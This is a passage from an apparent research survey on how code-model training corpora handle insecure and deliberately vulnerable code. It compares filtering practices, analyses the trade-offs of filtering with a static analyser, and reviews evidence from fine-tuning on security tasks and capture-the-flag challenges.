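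The experiments with SVEN, SafeCoder, HexaCoder and LPO do not show whether real teaching files would help. All of them fine-tuned already pretrained models, and none reports a separate result for code from teaching repositories. The 145 million commits used for SafeCoder may well include students' repairs of training applications, but He, Vero and colleagues did not separate these from repairs to ordinary software.

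## Filtering and labelling insecure code in practice, and what removal costs

Fine-tuning on pairs corrects a model that has already learned from public code. Corpus builders could also remove or label insecure code before pretraining. Most filter out malware, passwords or untidy files. Only one of the projects compared below describes a step that looks for vulnerabilities, and none describes a step for intentionally insecure code.

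### What dataset builders remove

The table compares four projects. Lozhkov and colleagues built the corpus for StarCoder2. *aiXcoder-7B* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a code-completion model from the Chinese company aiXcoder. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes an open code model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The newest, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), describes a recipe for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, using repositories from an Nvidia corpus.

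| | Malware | Passwords and keys | General quality | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 | Virus scan | Placeholders | Rules against long lines, generated files and data files | None described |
| aiXcoder-7B | Partial, inherited from The Stack | Placeholders | Scores for repositories, rules for files | Deletes files that SonarQube flags |
| Seed-Coder | None described | None described | Rating by a language model | None described |
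| Midtraining recipe | None described | Drops the repository or redacts the key | Rules on size, duplicates and links between files | None described |

A builder listed as "None described" may still have filtered or labelled insecure code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* points out that no widely adopted standard requires builders to screen a corpus for CWE weaknesses or to document how common they are.

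Most of these filters would miss a vulnerable-by-design application. A virus scanner does not detect SQL injection flaws, and it may remove more explanations of attacks than vulnerable programs. StarCoder2's scanner flagged 2,736 Markdown files, some of which may have been articles that quoted malicious code. IBM's *Granite Code Models* (2024) describes the same scanner and the same tool for replacing passwords, along with a filter for abusive language.

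The midtraining recipe is stricter about passwords. It drops any repository that contains server-side secrets, such as keys for a cloud service, and redacts the keys that mobile apps and web pages commonly carry. This could remove a whole application built to teach about misplaced keys if its planted keys look real, but it would keep one that teaches SQL injection and contains no keys.

ByteDance had a language model rate 222,066 files, trained a smaller model to reproduce the ratings, and discarded roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of all files. The rating criteria include readability, modularity, clarity and reusability, but not security. They also include the absence of logical errors, which could cover some vulnerabilities, but an SQL query built by joining strings returns the right results for ordinary input. A tidy, well-commented lesson on SQL injection should therefore score well.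 A small CTF challenge may score poorly, because the prompt assigns zero to files that have hardly any logic or consist mostly of data.

SonarQube, a static analyser that also reports untidy code, is the only filter in the table that could catch the SQL injection itself. Jiang and colleagues' description of this step doesn't say which findings led them to delete a file or how many files they deleted. They tested the model on six sets of completion tasks that measure accuracy, so the results can't show whether the step made the model's code more secure.

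Builders also treat popularity as a sign of quality. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) sets a minimum of ten stars per repository. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters that remove repositories with few stars or no activity in recent years from its software-engineering data. Rules like these probably remove most student copies of security-training applications and most old CTF challenges, which organisers rarely update after the contest. Juice Shop, a popular security-training application that its developers still update, would probably pass both papers' filters.

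Closed laboratories disclose even less. Evertz, Risse and colleagues, in *Chasing Shadows* (2026), give the example of GPT-4, whose training data OpenAI described only as "a variety of licensed, created, and publicly available data sources". No closed laboratory appears to have published how it filters insecure code. Outsiders therefore can't check whether filtering explains some of the improvement that Santos de Moura and colleagues measured in OpenAI's models.

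StarCoder2's filters did not make its models secure. Lozhkov and colleagues tested the models on the scenarios by Pearce and colleagues, and 39.2% of the largest model's valid programs contained the flaw being tested for. The rate was 39.8% for the middle model and 12.2% for the smallest, although those two were trained on the same selection of code. Lozhkov and colleagues suspect that models that write more working code also write more exploitable code. Because the rate differed threefold between models trained on the same files, one model's rate of insecure suggestions is weak evidence of how clean its corpus was.

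### Classifiers that favour educational code

One popular kind of quality filter favours teaching material. It goes back to *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), for which Microsoft researchers had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 code samples by their value to a student learning basic programming. They then trained a classifier on those ratings to score the rest of the code.

Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *SmolLM2* to build Stack-Edu, a reduced version of StarCoder2's corpus. The language model Llama 3 rated code samples out of five. The first point was for valid code, the second for practical content, the third for introducing key concepts with some comments, the fourth for self-contained code "similar to a school exercise, a tutorial, or a Python course section", and the fifth for step-by-step explanations. The researchers trained a classifier for each of 15 programming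 languages to reproduce these ratings, and kept files with at least three points, or two for Java.

The prompt does not mention security, so a flawed tutorial can earn as many points as a sound one. Because a flawed tutorial is still teaching material, this filter is more likely to keep it than ordinary code with the same flaw. Scores for teaching applications are harder to predict. A short, commented lesson on one vulnerability might earn four points, while a file from Juice Shop looks like ordinary online shop code and might earn two. Nobody appears to have published scores for either.

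The sizes of the dataset before and after filtering do set a limit on how much the filter could favour such code:

share after = share before × (fraction of this code kept ÷ fraction of all code kept)

A type of file's share of the data grows most when the classifier keeps every file of that type. Its new share is then its original share divided by the fraction of all code that the classifier keeps.

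| Language | Before (billion tokens) | After (billion tokens) | Kept | Greatest possible growth in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 44.9 | 9.07 | 20% | 5.0 times |
| JavaScript | 45.3 | 11.1 | 25% | 4.1 times |
| Python | 50.6 | 21.8 | 43% | 2.3 times |
| Java | 45.6 | 42.1 | 92% | 1.1 times |

For example, if flawed tutorials made up 0.1% of the PHP code and the classifier kept all of them, they would make up 0.5% of the filtered code. The filter can hardly change anything for Java because the threshold is lower.

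Educational code might also be safer than average, because people who explain code carefully may write it carefully. Stack-Edu is public, so researchers could run a static analyser on the files the filter kept and those it removed. Ben Allal and colleagues chose their thresholds mainly by how well the resulting models programmed. In Python, the share of HumanEval problems solved rose from 20.7% to 25.6%. No published experiment appears to have measured how an educational filter affects the security of a model's code.

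Newer projects use the same classifiers more selectively. *Olmo 3* (2025) samples from the highest-scoring fifth of the score groups in each language. *IMU-1* (2026) requires a score above 3.75 in the first stage of training and above 4.1 in the second. At that level, commercial-looking files from a training application will mostly be removed, while tutorials remain. Ben Allal and colleagues saved part of Stack-Edu for the end of pretraining, where they expected good data to have the most effect. A flawed tutorial in that data may also have a larger effect.

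### The cost of filtering with a static analyser

Filtering out vulnerable code can also remove sound code. Suppose a corpus contains one million functions, 1% of them vulnerable. A static analyser flags half of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, and the builder deletes everything flagged.

| | Vulnerable functions | Sound functions | Vulnerable share |
|---|---|---|---|
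| Before filtering | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1.0% |
| Deleted | 5,000 | 49,500 | 9.2% |
| Left in the corpus | 5,000 | 940,500 | 0.53% |

The builder deletes almost ten sound functions for each vulnerable one because sound functions are so much more common. The vulnerable share falls only to 0.53%, mainly because the 5,000 flaws that the analyser missed stay in the corpus. Even if the analyser raised no false alarms, the share would still be 0.50%.

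Losing about 5% of the functions is acceptable in itself, since ByteDance discards roughly 10% of its files as untidy. Which functions are lost matters more. Analysers tend to raise false alarms about code that handles databases, files and passwords, and a model needs safe examples of such code. Suppose 10,000 of the functions query a database and 1,000 of those are vulnerable. If the analyser flags half of the vulnerable functions and half of the safe ones, removing the flagged functions leaves 5,000, of which 500 are vulnerable. The vulnerable share is still 10%, and the model has lost half of its safe examples of database queries.

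Deleting whole files, as Jiang and colleagues did, adds to the loss, because one flagged function causes every sound function in the same file to be removed. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for general quality filters. Strict rules removed too much of the corpus, while using no rules left too much noise, so its developers settled on relaxed rules.

Real analysers can do better than the invented one. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) describes a detector that found 79% of the insecure programs in a hand-labelled sample of model-written code, and 96% of its reports were correct. The 96% would not carry over to a corpus, because it depends on how common flaws are in the code being tested. If half of the labelled programs were insecure (an assumption made only for this calculation), the detector wrongly flagged about 3.3% of the sound ones. Filtering the invented corpus at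 these rates would delete 7,900 vulnerable functions and about 32,600 sound ones. The vulnerable share would fall to 0.22%, but fewer than one in five of the detector's reports would be correct.

*Towards Trustworthy LLMs for Code* (2024) proposes running an analyser on the whole training corpus but warns about the time and computing power this needs, noting that DeepSeek-Coder's corpus has 603 million files. At an illustrative one second per file, the scan would take 19 years on one processor or a week on a thousand, which is little computing compared with training a large model. Deeper analysis is harder to scale, as CodeQL's failures on most of the SafeCoder projects showed.

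An analyser may well catch deliberate flaws more often than accidental ones, because toolmakers use Juliet and Juice Shop to test their scanners. The filter would then work best on clearly labelled teaching code, which a model might have learned to distinguish from ordinary code anyway, and worst on unnoticed mistakes.

### Excluding, labelling, rewriting or separating teaching code

Builders can look for intentionally insecure code by project name, which they can't do for accidental flaws. Security organisations publish lists of training applications so that students can find them. A builder could start from such a list and choose among four treatments.

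| Treatment | What the builder needs to know | Closest published test |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the projects | Their names and the location of every copy | Removing functions that an analyser flagged, in fine-tuning |
| Keep them with a label | The same, and where to put the label so that it comes before the code | Security tags for smart contracts, in fine-tuning |
| Rewrite the code | Where the flaw is and how to repair it | Fine-tuning on repaired Python files |
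| Move them to a separate security dataset | Names, copies and which files are vulnerable | Fine-tuning on solved CTF challenges, with the pretraining corpus unchanged |

Nobody appears to have tested any of these treatments on a corpus of teaching repositories.

Excluding deliberately insecure repositories such as WebGoat would need little new engineering, because builders already remove listed repositories for other reasons. The midtraining recipe leaves out the repositories behind SWE-bench, a programming test, and their forks, so that models can't learn the answers. Lozhkov and colleagues removed 1,561 repositories at their owners' request.

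Copies under other names are harder to remove. A builder can find identical files by their hashes, even if a dataset lists the wrong repository as their origin. Finding edited copies requires a search for near-duplicates, which would also turn up versions that students have repaired. Deleting every match would therefore remove those secure versions too.

A list also misses projects that nobody has catalogued. One way to find them is to filter repositories by content. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), which collects programming tasks for agents, did this with about 23,000 repositories to screen out any that were tutorials, depended on special hardware or contained hardly any code. A similar filter could identify security lessons and challenges, but anyone building a training set would have to run it on many millions of repositories.

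Jahanshahi and Mockus recommend excluding problematic code from training data or at least flagging it as high risk. They also suggest treating files that nobody has modified with caution, since few people may have used or tested them. Such files would include many CTF challenges and more than half of the files in The Stack v2.

Labelling keeps the code but requires the label to reach the training text. Some recent projects have made this easier, though security was not their aim. The midtraining recipe puts each repository's README before its code files, and a notice about intentional flaws needs to come before the code. But the recipe also strips licence headers, which could remove a warning the author put in the same comment. ByteDance trains Seed-Coder on 74 million code changes from popular repositories, and each example includes the project's README.

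The builder can label known projects from a list, whereas the control tags described earlier rely on an analyser that misses flaws. But these labels don't cover accidental flaws in other code.

Rewriting code appeals to model developers who don't want to lose data. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) criticises Stack-Edu for discarding low-scoring code that a language model could have improved. Olmo 3's developers used the paper's method on Python code, with one step to improve the style and another to optimise the code. Training on 5 billion tokens of the rewritten code raised their model's HumanEval score by 5.0 points.

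These rewrites were meant to make code clearer and more efficient, but they could make a teaching example worse. If a language model gives a function called `bad` a more descriptive name and removes the comment about its flaw, the vulnerability remains in a professional-looking function. The rewriting model might also repair the flaw without being asked, but builders can't rely on this. In HexaCoder's trial, GPT-4 repaired fewer than half of the vulnerable programs when given neither an analyser's report nor a hint. A repaired security lesson would also do little to teach a model what the vulnerability looks like.

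### What models gain from insecure code

Removing all insecure code could make a model worse at security work, and developers increasingly rely on models to find and repair flaws. A model that has seen few database queries built by joining strings might not recognise the danger in one when reviewing code. A separate security dataset could preserve this knowledge while keeping the flaws out of ordinary training text.

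*Antares* (2026) describes a dataset of this kind, with tasks covering 255 CWE types. Each task gives a model a complete program with a known vulnerability, and training rewards the model for naming the files that contain the vulnerability. The model has to read vulnerable code but is not rewarded for writing it, which avoids the main problem with predicting insecure files in pretraining.

*TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple way to check whether filtering has reduced a model's security knowledge. The test gives a model the vulnerable and repaired versions of a real function and asks it to choose one, without mentioning security. Across 14 models, the share of secure choices for C and C++ ranged from 48%, about chance, to 88%. Asking for the more secure version raised the average by only two percentage points.

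The test has some weaknesses for this purpose. Many repairs add a check, so a model could score well by favouring the longer function, and the public repairs may have been in the models' training data. Still, researchers could give the test to two models, one trained with insecure code and one without. Damie and colleagues compared finished models from different companies, whose training data differed in many other ways.

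The best evidence that deliberately insecure programs improve security skills comes from capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, 2025) took 658 challenges from a public archive maintained by pwn.college, a teaching project at Arizona State University. They set up each challenge in an isolated environment and had two existing models try to solve it. The models solved 274 challenges. From the successful attempts, the researchers kept 486 records of the models' reasoning, commands and results, at most two per challenge.

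They fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on these records and tested them on three other collections of CTF challenges, after removing any overlap with the training set. Scores rose by up to 9.9 percentage points, a substantial gain from fewer than 500 examples, and the largest model solved 31.9% of the challenges on the first attempt. Some of the gain may come from practice with the tools, since the agents used the same software setup in training and testing.

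The experiment supports keeping challenges for security training, but not necessarily in a pretraining corpus. Its training examples show how to solve a challenge, whereas a repository often contains only the vulnerable program. Zhuo and colleagues also started with models that were already trained, and did not remove challenge code from those models' earlier training data. They therefore tested adding a security dataset, not moving challenge code from the pretraining corpus into one.

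All three of their tests measure skill at CTF challenges, not how often the models write insecure code for ordinary requests. These skills may overlap less than expected. Only 21 of the 658 challenges concern websites, compared with 228 on cryptography, so the models had little practice with the login forms and database queries that programmers ask for every day. In the *SecPI* experiments, training on another kind of contest problem made code less secure. No published study appears to have checked whether training on CTF challenges makes a model's code more or less secure.
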